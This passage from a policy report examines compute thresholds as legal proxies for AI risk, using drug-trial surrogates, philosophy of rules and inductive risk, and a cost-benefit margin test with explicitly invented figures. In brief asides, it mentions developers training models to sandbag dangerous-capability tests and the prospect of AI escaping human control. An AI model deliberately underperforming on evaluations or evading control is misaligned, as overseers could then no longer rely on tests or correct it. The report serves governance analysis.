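Two patients with the same number of premature beats should therefore have the same chance of dying, whether or not they take the drug. Flecainide and encainide did not meet this condition. If they had, patients on the drugs would have died less often, because they had fewer premature beats.

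The fourth condition is also the hardest to establish. Researchers can find evidence that a drug acts by another route, but finding none may only mean that the trial was too small. A surrogate that passes for one drug can fail for the next, which may have different side effects. If the criterion had to hold for all future drugs, it would come close to the lawlike standard, and few surrogates could meet it.

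Compute fails the same test if T is a model's capability, S is its training compute and Z is the developer's training method, because the method affects capability even when the compute is the same.

#### How large must the effect be?

Statisticians later replaced the yes-or-no question with one of degree. They collect earlier trials of similar drugs that measured both outcomes and check how well a drug's effect on the surrogate predicted its effect on survival. In 2006 Tomasz Burzykowski and Marc Buyse proposed summarizing the result with the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that would let researchers predict, with 95% confidence, that a new drug has some effect on the true outcome.

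In simplified form, suppose that earlier trials follow the line

effect on survival = 0.6 × (effect on surrogate) + error

where each effect is the fall in the natural logarithm of the rate of events, such as deaths for survival and tumor growth for the surrogate. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and, for simplicity, that the researchers know the line exactly. The predicted survival effect is reliably above zero only when 0.6 times the surrogate effect exceeds 1.96σ, so the threshold is 1.96σ / 0.6. The figures are invented.

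| σ | Surrogate threshold effect | Fall in tumor growth rate that a new drug must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.16 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 28% |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 48% |

A weak surrogate can therefore still be useful, but a new drug must have a much larger effect on it than on a strong one before anyone can infer a benefit. The line describes only the kinds of drugs in the earlier trials, so a drug that works by a new mechanism may not follow it.

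The same calculation applies to the invented figures used earlier for strength, where the difference in the logarithm of two developers' methods had a standard deviation of 0.71. A regulator could be equally confident that one model was more capable than another only if it had used 10^(1.96 × 0.71), or about 25 times, as much compute. Developers just above and just below a legal threshold differ by far less than that.

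The FDA went on using surrogates after the trial. Under its accelerated approval program, set up in 1992, a company can sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug has an effect on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw its approval if the trials fail.

### Where compute thresholds fit

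The three regularities differ most in stability. Mammals' bodies change too slowly to matter to a regulator, so a tenfold dosing margin that is adequate today will still be adequate in fifty years. The link between computer ratings and military usefulness changed within a few years. Compute thresholds resemble the computer limits much more than the dosing margin, since even a tenfold margin would be used up in about two years if training efficiency rose threefold a year.

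Extra heartbeats predicted death fairly well among untreated patients. This gave doctors false confidence, because the relationship didn't show what would happen when drugs altered the heartbeats. Compute is a better proxy in one respect, because it contributes causally to capability. But developers can also change their methods, which affect capability in ways that compute doesn't measure, much as the drugs affected survival in ways that the heartbeat count didn't measure.

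The chip controls are the closest parallel for what happens to a regularity once a regulation relies on it. Nvidia's response shows that a large technology company will redesign a product to fit a published limit when enough sales depend on it. A chipmaker whose products exceeded the export limits lost a market, so it had a stronger reason to redesign than a developer who faces only reports and tests. Distillation resembles clustering, in which buyers combined machines that were assessed individually under the rule, because a developer can use it to combine what several separately counted training runs have produced.

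Like a compute threshold, the starting dose sets where close observation begins, and what researchers observe afterwards determines the next step. But every new drug goes through that observation, however low its starting dose, while a model below a compute threshold may never be tested. Because researchers in the heart trial counted deaths in both groups, they found in ten months that its surrogate was unreliable. A regulator would likewise have to test some exempt models to learn what a compute threshold was missing.

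## How reliable must a proxy be for a given legal consequence?

The FDA can use a formula with a disputed exponent to recommend a starting dose because the likely error is small compared with the safety factor and doctors monitor the effects. If the agency used the same formula to decide which drugs to ban, there would be no such monitoring to catch its mistakes. So how reliable a proxy must be depends on what happens to the cases it selects and to those it passes over.

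### Rules that apply where they fail

Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes a legal rule as an entrenched generalization. A minimum driving age of sixteen rests on the generalization that younger people drive less responsibly, and officials apply it even though some fifteen-year-olds would drive well and some adults drive badly. In what Schauer calls particularistic decision-making, an official instead treats the generalization as a rule of thumb and drops it whenever it gives a wrong result. A police officer told to "ensure safe driving" has to judge each case, unlike one who follows a rule by ticketing everyone driving above 55 miles per hour.

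Any such rule will be over-inclusive, under-inclusive or both. A "No dogs allowed" sign in a restaurant excludes a well-behaved guide dog but not a pig. According to DeCew's review of Schauer's book on the subject, Schauer doesn't regard such rules as defective. Officials who may depart from a rule will also make mistakes, and Schauer argues that a legislature should compare their mistakes with those the rule produces, by how often they happen and how much harm they do. If the mistakes are equally harmful, a procedure that produces six in a thousand cases is better than one that produces ten, even if each of the six looks foolish on its own.

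A compute threshold in a statutory definition is a rule of this kind. Schauer discusses *United States v. Locke*, in which a statute required filing "before December 31". Lawmakers had obviously drafted the deadline badly, but the Supreme Court held that claimants who filed on December 31 were too late. A California court would presumably read the state's compute threshold just as literally.

The European threshold is less entrenched because it creates a presumption that a provider can rebut, the kind Schauer calls epistemic. He also observes that narrowing a rule seems to assert less authority than broadening it. A waiter who lets a guide dog into a restaurant with a "no dogs" sign takes a small step, but if he extends the sign to pigs, customers may ask who gave him that power. The European Commission can narrow its rule by accepting a provider's rebuttal and broaden it by designating models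 below the threshold. Legislators who withhold the power to designate limit officials' discretion, but have to accept that the rule will miss dangerous models below the threshold.

### How sure a regulator has to be

The philosopher Richard Rudner made a comparison similar to Schauer's in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He argued that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand much more confidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. The risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one is now called inductive risk.

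Suppose that discarding a batch costs $10,000 in both of his examples (all figures here are invented). If selling a lethal batch of the drug would do $10 million of harm, the maker should discard it once the probability of contamination exceeds 0.1%. If selling bad buckles would cost $40,000 in refunds, the maker should discard them only when the probability of a defect exceeds 25%.

Some philosophers replied that scientists should report only the probability and leave the decision to others. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the probability, and so has made the same kind of judgment again. Jeffrey (1956) denied that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is the scientist's job. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive risk and values in science*, extended Rudner's point to the internal stages of research, using studies of dioxins, which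 are toxic chemicals.

Compute estimates raise a similar problem. The compute used for GLM-4, a Chinese model near the European threshold, is uncertain by a factor of ten, so an analyst who has to choose one number in effect decides whether the law covers the model. Such a rough estimate is good enough if the only consequence is a letter from the Commission, but it could not justify a fine.

*Practical Values and Uncertainty* applies the idea to regulators. It argues that choosing how strictly to regulate includes deciding whether over-regulation or under-regulation would be more acceptable in a given case.

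### Adequate for what?

In *Model Evaluation*, Parker (2020) similarly argues that scientists should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, because an imperfect model can still do a job well. On her stronger definition, a model is adequate if people who use it in a certain type of situation are very likely to achieve their purpose. For example, when trained forecasters run a storm-surge model in the usual way, it may reliably predict whether the sea will pass a hazardous level at certain places in the next 48 hours. The same model may fail with other users or poorer starting data.

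Adequacy therefore depends on the target, the user, the method, the circumstances and the goal together. Parker doesn't discuss legal proxies, but a count of operations is also a tool that people use for a purpose. The same count may be adequate for an office that can also designate models below the threshold, but not for one that can't. It may be adequate for choosing which developers must file a report, but not for choosing which training runs to stop.

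When nobody can tell whether a scientific model is adequate for one purpose, Parker suggests considering an easier purpose that is still of interest. Heim and Koessler do something similar when they use compute to identify AI models worth testing instead of AI models that are dangerous. Parker also notes that a later step can correct a model's errors, as when weather forecasters adjust its output for known biases. Tests can likewise clear safe AI models that fall above a compute threshold, but they can't correct for dangerous ones below it, because the threshold doesn't trigger tests for them.

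Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, warns that judging data by their adequacy for a purpose can fail when different people produce and use the data. Her example comes from research on microbes, but compute counts are also produced by one group, developers, and used by another, regulators. Without an agreed standard for counting, a developer may keep a figure that is adequate for planning its budget but useless for comparing its model with a rival's.

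### The margin test

Parker's definition requires that users be "very likely" to succeed, and Rudner's argument implies that how likely they must be depends on how bad failure would be. Combining these ideas gives a simple test for a legal threshold. The test is this report's own, but it uses standard decision theory.

Call a model dangerous if it will contribute to a catastrophe unless somebody intervenes. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, c the cost of imposing a duty on it, and L the loss that the duty would avert if the model were dangerous. The duty averts an expected loss of p × L, so it is worth imposing when

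p × L > c, or p > c/L

A compute threshold is adequate for a duty as long as p is above c/L for models over the threshold and below c/L for models under it. How stable the regularity must be depends on how far p can move for either group before it crosses c/L.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose p is 5% for models above the threshold and 0.05% for models below it, and a catastrophe costs $1 billion. Notifying the government costs a developer $100,000 and gives officials a one-in-ten chance of preventing the catastrophe, so L is $100 million. Testing the model and securing its weights costs $5 million and prevents half of catastrophes. A ban on training prevents all of them but costs $300 million in lost benefits.

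| Duty | c | L | c/L | Margin above the threshold | Margin below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | $100,000 | $100 million | 0.1% | 50-fold | 2-fold |
| Testing and security | $5 million | $500 million | 1% | 5-fold | 20-fold |
| Training ban | $300 million | $1 billion | 30% | None (p is 6 times too low) | 600-fold |

A duty to notify the government is justified for models above the threshold, and it would still be worth its cost there if officials had overestimated the danger fiftyfold. But if the probability that a model below the threshold is dangerous doubles, from 0.05% to 0.1%, exempting those models no longer has a net benefit. Suppose there are 40 models above the threshold, two of them dangerous, and 2,000 below it, one of them dangerous. Notifying the government of the 40 costs $4 million and averts an expected $200 million in harm. Extending the duty to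 the other 2,000 would cost $200 million and avert $100 million. If two of the 2,000 were dangerous, the costs and benefits of extending it would be equal.

The training ban fails because 19 of every 20 models it stopped would have been harmless, and the harm it prevented is too small to justify stopping them.

A light duty can tolerate a lot of over-inclusion, but it is worth imposing on almost any model, so the case for exempting models below the threshold is weak. The lightest duty is therefore not the one that best tolerates a poor proxy. The two margins always multiply to 100, the ratio of 5% to 0.05%, and they are equal, at tenfold each, only when a duty's c/L is 0.5%. Two duties can share one threshold only if their c/L ratios differ by a factor of less than 100. Here the ratios for notification and a ban differ by a factor of 300, so no single threshold could suit both, however large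 the catastrophe.

#### Time and the exact position of the threshold

Margins shrink as training methods improve. If the probability that a model of a given size is dangerous triples each year, in step with training efficiency, the twofold margin for notification would last less than eight months and the twentyfold margin for testing about 33 months. These figures come from the lifetime formula for a fixed threshold.

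The averages also don't show the risk from models near the threshold. A model trained with slightly more than 10^26 FLOP is hardly more likely to be dangerous than one trained with slightly less, so the best threshold is the amount of compute at which p equals c/L. Suppose p is 0.5% at 10^26 FLOP and rises in proportion to compute. Notification should then start at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, testing at 2 × 10^26 and a ban at 6 × 10^27. This favors several thresholds, with the lightest duty starting lowest. Existing laws mostly don't work this way. The EU uses one compute threshold for all its duties, and California separates lighter from heavier duties by revenue.

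### Tests before restrictions

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay from 2024, defends the kind of filter that Heim and Koessler recommend, in which compute determines which models are tested and the test results determine which are restricted. The essay argues that testing every new model instead would mean thousands of evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no risk, which would crush startups. The illustrative figures support this argument, since testing and securing the 2,000 exempt models would cost $10 billion and avert an expected $500 million in harm.

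The second stage also changes the result for a ban. Suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Among the 40 models above the threshold, it flags on average 1.8 of the two dangerous models and 1.9 of the 38 harmless ones. A flagged model then has a 49% chance of being dangerous, which is above the 30% that a ban requires. Officials could therefore justify banning a model above the threshold if it also failed a good test, but not if they knew only its compute count.

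Transformer suggested placing the threshold between GPT-4's compute and what people then expected for GPT-5, and raising it if the tests found nothing alarming. Both parts of this advice look weaker now. A threshold at the size of GPT-4.5 would probably have missed GPT-5, which seems to have used less compute. And a year of clean results for models of a given size doesn't show that next year's models of that size, which will use better methods, will be safe. The essay set aside whether thresholds should rise or fall in the long run.

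### Proposals to stop training

Some proposals attach a very heavy consequence to compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system that would prevent anyone from training a model beyond a set amount of compute. Chips would have built-in limits on operations or need a license to keep working. Governments would track chips from factory to data center, check who buys them, and restrict exports and production. The paper mentions 10^25 FLOP as the kind of initial ceiling that regulatory proposals cite.

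Al Ramiah and colleagues call compute a pragmatic, indirect proxy for risk, much as defenders of notification do. They accept it as the basis for a ban because they believe the potential loss is enormous and includes a permanent loss of human control over AI. The table uses the same probabilities and costs for the three duties as the earlier example and changes only the size of the catastrophe.

| Loss from a catastrophe | Notification worth imposing on | Testing and security worth imposing on | Training ban worth imposing on |
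|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Models above the threshold | Models above the threshold | No models |
| $10 billion | All models | Models above the threshold | Models above the threshold |
| $100 billion | All models | All models | Models above the threshold |
| $1 trillion | All models | All models | All models |

If L is $10 billion, c/L for a ban falls from 30% to 3%, so a 5% chance of danger is enough to justify it. Two people can therefore agree on how well compute tracks danger and still disagree about banning large training runs, because they disagree about L. But someone who accepts the larger loss should also want notification to cover models below the threshold. If L were a trillion dollars, the ban would cover every model, and compute would no longer determine which models are banned.

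Supporters of a pause would reasonably object to that last row because p should fall as the catastrophe gets larger. A small model may have some chance of helping a criminal but practically none of escaping human control. Supporters could also point out that better methods raise the probability above the threshold. If it tripled every year, it would rise from 5% to 30% in about 20 months, and a ban would then pass even for a $1 billion catastrophe.

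However, a ban's benefits should include only the losses that a milder duty would not avert. In the $10 billion case, testing and security already avert half the loss for $5 million. Replacing them with a ban averts another $5 billion for another $295 million, so the ban needs a probability of at least 5.9%, a threshold it narrowly misses. Avoidance would weaken the case for a ban further. If half of those who would have built a dangerous model above the ceiling instead built an equally dangerous one below it, the ban would avert only half as much.

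Whether tests can replace a ban depends on how much they miss. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that evaluations of dangerous capabilities can't detect failures nobody has thought of. If the test in the earlier example caught only 20% of dangerous models, a flagged model would have a 17% chance of being dangerous, and a model that passed would still have a 4% chance, barely less than before the test. Officials would then have to choose between a ban that mostly stops harmless models and a test that gives little assurance when a model passes. So the dispute over pause thresholds depends largely on the size of L and the quality of the tests.

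They propose an expert panel that would revise the ceiling quickly as methods improve. The panel would lower it when a model reached a given score on broad tests with less compute than the previous best, and would leave a substantial safety margin because such tests are imprecise.

### Nobody knows p

One objection is that the test depends on a probability nobody can estimate. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* contrasts AI with aviation, where engineers have accident records and known types of failure. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) makes a serious attempt to estimate expected harm directly. It multiplies the number of attacks of each kind in a year by the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm a successful attack does, then subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI.

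Suppose there are 1,000 attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each successful attack does $5 million of harm, for a total of $100 million. If an AI model raises the number of attacks to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the harm rises to $225 million, so the model is responsible for $125 million. Anterola and colleagues also adjust for how the developer releases the model, since anyone can copy and modify a model with public weights. Making the weights public does not change the model's compute count.

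Even the harm that would occur without AI is hard to estimate. They use an estimate of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. They describe the other figures in their cyber calculation as illustrative, and for biological weapons they found too little evidence to propose any number.

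A legislature doesn't need to know p, only whether it is above or below c/L. For notification above the compute threshold, the estimate of p could be wrong by a factor of 50 without changing the decision. But below the threshold the margin is only twofold, and the decision requires a more precise estimate than anyone has.

The lighter the duty, the more exempt models a regulator must test to show that few enough of them are dangerous. Suppose she tests n of them with a test that never misses a dangerous model, and finds no dangerous ones. If the true share of dangerous models were c/L, this would happen with probability (1 − c/L)^n. To be 95% confident that the share is lower, she needs n large enough to bring this probability down to 5%. That takes 9 models when c/L is 30% and 299 when it is 1%. For notification, where c/L is 0.1%, it takes 2,995, which is more than all the exempt models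 in the example. In practice, then, legislators who exempt models from a very light duty are relying on judgment.

Researchers disagree about what governments should do while the evidence is this limited. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, wants policymakers to prioritize rigorous evidence and scientific consensus, and proposes that the largest AI conference help form that consensus. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks, and that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more evidence to delay regulation. They think the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence about the risks.

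The margin test supports each side on a different duty. It is reasonable to require consensus before imposing a ban that costs $300 million, but it would be a mistake to require it before imposing a notification duty that costs $100,000, especially since notification is one way to learn p.

### Can anyone compare the losses?

The test divides a cost in money by a loss that may consist of deaths, and some people will reject that division. Legislators in California and New York have already come close to making it. Their laws, as Anterola and colleagues summarize them, define a catastrophic risk by death or serious injury to more than 50 people or by more than $1 billion in damage. This definition puts both kinds of loss in one category with one set of duties, though it doesn't set a dollar value on a life.

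A legislature that refuses to compare c with L still makes the comparison implicitly. If it accepts the illustrative probabilities and imposes a duty above the threshold but not below it, it acts as if c/L were between 0.05% and 5%. Rudner advised scientists to be precise about such value judgments, because people who make them unconsciously make them haphazardly.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that governments do this openly for high-risk AI systems by setting an acceptable failure rate after public deliberation, much as expert consensus produced aviation's standard of one in a billion. It reports that no major jurisdiction has set such a rate, and argues that engineers and companies should not choose it themselves. This is a sensible division of work, with researchers estimating p and elected officials accountable for c/L.

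Money is a poor measure when L is effectively infinite, as it might be for human extinction. Then c/L is zero and any nonzero p justifies banning everything. People who propose a ceiling instead of a total ban evidently don't reason this way, because they accept some risk from models below the ceiling.

### Equal treatment

A developer could accept all the arithmetic and still complain that the rule is unfair. Her model was trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations and is harmless, while a rival's was trained with 9 × 10^25 and is dangerous, but only she has to comply. Showing that the rule averts a loss for society doesn't answer her complaint, which is about how the law treats her.

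Schauer's account gives a partial answer. If officials judged each model individually, error or favoritism would also lead them to treat similar developers differently, and nobody could predict the result. A published threshold applies to every developer in the same way. That seems sufficient to justify a duty to file a report, since a harmless developer loses little by filing, and her complaint is much like that of a careful fifteen-year-old who isn't allowed to drive.

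The answer is much weaker for a ban. In the $10 billion example a ban passes the margin test, yet 19 of the 20 developers it stops have done nothing dangerous, and each loses a project worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Fairness therefore seems to require giving the developer a chance to show that the generalization is wrong in her case, which the cost calculation leaves out. European providers have that chance once a model is finished. If the government stops a training run in advance, the developer has no finished model to test, so she can't produce the strongest evidence in her favor. She could offer results from smaller models trained with the same recipe, but the government would have to trust a prediction about abilities that scaling laws don't predict.

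## What should a rule say about the limits of its proxy?

A developer who wants to argue that her model is an exception has to know what it would be an exception to. A statute with a compute threshold usually contains a number and a method of counting, but not the claim that justified the number. Under the bounded standard, legislators may rely on a regularity that holds only in a certain domain and for a certain time, provided that they state both. Mitchell held that anyone who uses an unstable generalization needs to know the conditions under which it has held. She was writing about scientists, but a legislature could meet the same need by including five things in the rule, or in a document published with it:

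- the class of models for which compute should indicate danger
- the conditions that the claim assumes, such as how developers divide their compute
- the date on which the claim lapses unless someone renews it
- the measurements that would show that it has failed
- a way to cover dangerous models that the threshold misses and to release harmless ones that it catches

### Writing the claim down

A rule could state the limits of its compute threshold in a claim like this one, which uses invented figures: "Until the end of 2028, fewer than 1 in 100 general-purpose language models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP will pass test V, provided that pre-training took at least half of the compute and the model did not learn from a stronger model's outputs." Here V is an agreed test of some dangerous skill. Anyone with enough test results can check whether this claim is false, which they can't do with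 the threshold alone.

If a developer spent most of its compute on reasoning training, the claim doesn't cover its model. The regulator then has no ground for presuming the model either harmless or dangerous. She could ask for a short declaration or run a quick test. If most new models fell outside the claim's conditions, the claim would be useless even if nobody had shown it to be false.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that President Biden's 2023 order set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data," such as protein sequences. Analysts at Epoch soon found that a developer could avoid both thresholds by mixing every known protein sequence into a larger body of text. The data would then not be primarily biological, so the lower threshold would not apply, and training could still stay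 under 10^26 operations.

The expiry date follows from how much error the legislature will accept. If it accepts a threshold three times too high, the claim should last 12 months when the compute needed for an ability falls threefold a year, and about 7 months when it falls sixfold a year.

A claim can also expire because of an event. Brundage and colleagues want every audit of an AI company to state "explicit assumptions and validity conditions" and its findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. A legislature could do the same for a threshold, ending the claim as soon as several models below the threshold pass test V.

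The rule would also have to specify what happens when a claim about its proxy lapses. If the duties end, companies benefit from delaying the renewal. If the threshold instead falls automatically to a third of its value, they have a reason to supply the data that a review needs. The lower threshold seems the better default, at least for light duties.

### What European law provides

The European Union has the fullest set of these provisions. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, a model above the threshold "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities", though the provider can contest this. The Commission can also decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that a model below the threshold has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of models above it. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency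 rules* reports that this panel of 60 independent experts is now in place.

Bommasani and colleagues summarize the criteria for such a decision, which include the model's size, the cost and energy of training it, its benchmark results, and its reach, for instance at least 10,000 registered business users. The Commission could therefore designate a distilled model that does well on benchmarks, or a weaker one that thousands of companies depend on.

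Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act, a rule made under a power granted in the legislation, "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The article lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for an amendment, but these can justify opposite changes. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold if the law targets a dangerous ability, and more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it if the law targets the leading models. The phrase "state of the art" favors raising it, but the duties that the threshold triggers concern systemic risk.

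| What the rule should contain | European Union | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Class of models | General-purpose models | Foundation models |
| Conditions assumed | Not stated with the threshold | Not stated with the threshold |
| Expiry date | None, but the Commission must amend "when necessary" | None, but California has a review due by the start of 2027 |
| Measurements that would show failure | Not stated for the threshold, though criteria exist for judging single models | Not stated with the threshold |
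| Dangerous models below the threshold | The Commission can designate them | No power to designate |
| Harmless models above the threshold | The provider can contest the presumption | No presumption to contest |

The Commission has been slow to use its power to amend the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that it would brief member states on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, supported a revision together with a rebuttal mechanism, which suggests they did not think the existing right to contest the presumption was enough. In April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi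 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Amendments to the Act that July left the obligations for general-purpose models in place (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*), and the consolidated text kept the old threshold.

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In late August the Commission asked companies, including Chinese ones, for information about their safety and security measures. By 11 October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 of them, the news site Arab48 reported in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A request does not imply a violation, and the Commission has not named the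 companies. Neither report mentions a model that the Commission designated from below the threshold or a provider that successfully contested the presumption.

### The American states

California's threshold is part of the statute, so the Department of Technology can presumably only recommend a new one after its review, and the legislature would have to enact it. The New York and Illinois acts are not yet in force, so neither state has applied its threshold. If only California changed its definition, developers would have to work with two definitions, which gives each state a reason to wait for the others.

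Earlier American measures gave officials more power to revise the number. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that the 2023 order made 10^26 an interim figure and told the Secretary of Commerce to update the conditions "as needed on a regular basis". California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have created an office that could revise its compute thresholds in light of new technology and standards.

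A fixed date for review seems to help. In a survey for the Administrative Conference of the United States, federal agencies were more likely to carry out reviews when they had a clear interval ("at least every X years"). All of them said that periodic reviews had improved their rules at least some of the time, and more often where the underlying science was changing. The agencies were judging their own work, so the finding about improvement is less persuasive than the one about intervals. The two AI laws fit the pattern so far, since California's law sets a review date and its department has begun, while the Commission is only told to act "when necessary".

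### Correcting the number with tests

Capability evaluations could give a review something to work with. Suppose an office tests models of many sizes for a dangerous skill and fits the curve

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − m)))

where x is the base-10 logarithm of a model's training compute, m is the value of x at which half the models pass, and β measures how sharply the chance of passing rises with compute. If the legislature wants to cover every size of model with at least a 5% chance of passing, a figure it could take from the margin test, the threshold should be at x = m − 2.94/β, because the natural logarithm of 0.95/0.05 is 2.94. The figures below are invented.

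| Situation | Compute at which half pass (FLOP) | β | Threshold for a 5% chance (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review | 10^26 | 3 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Methods improve threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3 | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Developers' methods diverge | 10^26 | 1 | 1.1 × 10^23 |

When methods improve everywhere at the same pace, the curve shifts, and the office can restore the threshold's accuracy by lowering it threefold. When methods diverge, the curve flattens, and the office would have to lower the threshold about ninetyfold to keep missing few dangerous models. It would then also catch a great many harmless ones. In Mitchell's terms, changing the threshold can compensate for low stability but not for low strength. A falling β should therefore lead a legislature to replace compute with another measure.

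To estimate the curve, the office would need compute figures for models above and below the threshold, all counted the same way and with post-training listed separately. Existing laws don't require exempt developers to supply these figures. The office would have to test every model with similar tools and reasoning time, because both affect scores. It would also have to choose the models itself, since developers who expect bad results are less likely to volunteer. Anyone can test models with public weights, but these may differ from closed models of the same size.

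Some writers would adjust the unit itself for gains in efficiency. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes proposals to set the threshold in a particular year's effective compute, such as 10^25 FLOP at 2023 efficiency, much as governments adjust payments for inflation. But researchers have no agreed way to calculate effective compute, and they would first have to choose a measure of performance. Tests of a dangerous skill would be a measure closer to what legislators care about.

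### Why compute remains the first step

If tests are good enough to correct the threshold, a legislature might prefer to drop compute and use tests alone. But correcting a threshold is an easier task than judging a single model. Some errors partly cancel when an office fits a curve to a hundred models, whereas one model near the pass mark may be on the wrong side of it by chance. (Errors in the same direction don't cancel, for example if every test misses a skill that better prompting would bring out.)

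Timing is another obstacle because, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, a developer can hardly follow rules about its training data if it learns only after release that the rules apply. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes several problems with the tests themselves. Questions may have leaked into the training data, small changes in wording can change scores, and testers who choose different benchmarks can rank the same models differently. Showing that a model has an ability is also much easier than showing that it lacks one. Developers could also train a model to do badly on a known test of dangerous skills.

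There are also few people to do the testing. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at independent organizations that evaluate the safety of frontier AI. METR has perhaps 21 to 50 staff, and the UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. The evaluators depend on developers for access to future models, which may discourage them from publishing unwelcome findings.

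Brundage and colleagues, who define frontier AI by performance, acknowledge that imperfect proxies are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. Their one-year cutoff also has a weakness, because it covers many systems when progress is fast but very few when progress is slow and last year's best score is close to this year's.

### Spending and revenue as triggers

Some laws and bills add a financial condition. California reserves its heavier duties for developers with high revenue, and New York's original act set a minimum compute cost. The final version of Senate Bill 1047 covered only models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute.

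Such a cost condition depends on the price of compute as well as the link between compute and capability. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, a developer would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to meet both of the bill's conditions. If the price fell by 30% a year, the developer would need about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP two years later. Cheaper compute therefore raises the effective compute threshold, which helps spare small firms but is a problem if the aim is to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability.

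A legislature could instead base the trigger on a company's total annual spending on AI research. This would rely on capability following total research spending more closely than the size of any single training run, a pattern for which GPT-5 is some evidence. The trigger would still work if companies shifted from pre-training to reasoning training, and it would cover a small model distilled from a large one inside the same company. It would fail when a company with a modest budget copies methods or outputs from a richer one.

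For that reason, among others, Bommasani and colleagues advise against generic thresholds based on developer size. They cite DeepSeek as a small company that built influential models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may also count as small by number of employees, while a large manufacturer that is only trying out AI would count as big. A trigger based only on AI spending would exclude the manufacturer, but accountants would have to decide which costs belong to AI research.

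Revenue thresholds rely on a different regularity, which is that companies with large sales can afford to comply. This is probably more stable than any regularity about compute, but it has little to do with danger, since a lab funded by investors may have a very capable model and no revenue. Revenue is therefore a sensible basis for deciding which companies bear the most expensive duties, as long as another measure identifies the models that warrant concern.

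### Three objections to revisable thresholds

Companies plan training runs many months ahead, so a threshold that changes every year could disrupt their plans. Bertuzzi described the European threshold as an early test of how "regulatory adaptability meshes with legal predictability". A developer mainly needs to know which number will apply to the next run, so a legislature can fix the dates of revisions and apply each new number only to runs that start after a notice period. If the compute needed for an ability falls threefold a year, six months' notice leaves the threshold 1.7 times too high when it takes effect, and a year's notice leaves it three times too high. That seems acceptable when the duty has a wide margin. Fixed numbers can change too, as the computer export limit did seven times.

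The EU's Digital Services Act has a useful way to prevent frequent changes of status. It places extra duties on online services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Commission can lift them only if a service stays below that number for a whole year, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. In 2026 the Commission designated the gaming platform Roblox, which estimated its users at 46.6 million. An ordinary bad month could take Roblox below the threshold but would not end its extra duties. A model's training compute never falls, so an AI law would need another way to lift duties. It could lift them after a model has passed safety tests and a set period has gone by without serious incidents.

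The second objection is that an official who can move a threshold will attract pressure from the companies it affects. The worry is realistic, since France and Germany argued for a higher European threshold on the ground that it would help their own firms. It is a reason to write the test and the formula into the rule. If the law ties the threshold to a 5% chance of passing test V, an official who wants to raise it must produce test results, which outsiders can check. Companies would then try to influence the choice of test and the evaluators, who already depend on them for access. Brundage and colleagues discuss paying evaluators through an industry levy, insurers or a regulator, but report little evidence on how well these arrangements work.

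Fixed thresholds don't remove this pressure, because opponents can apply it while legislators are writing the law, as they did in California. Discretion to designate single models is harder to constrain than discretion to set a threshold, because each decision concerns one named company. Published reasons and a right to contest the decision would help. The European scientific panel can at least make it harder for the Commission to overlook a model.

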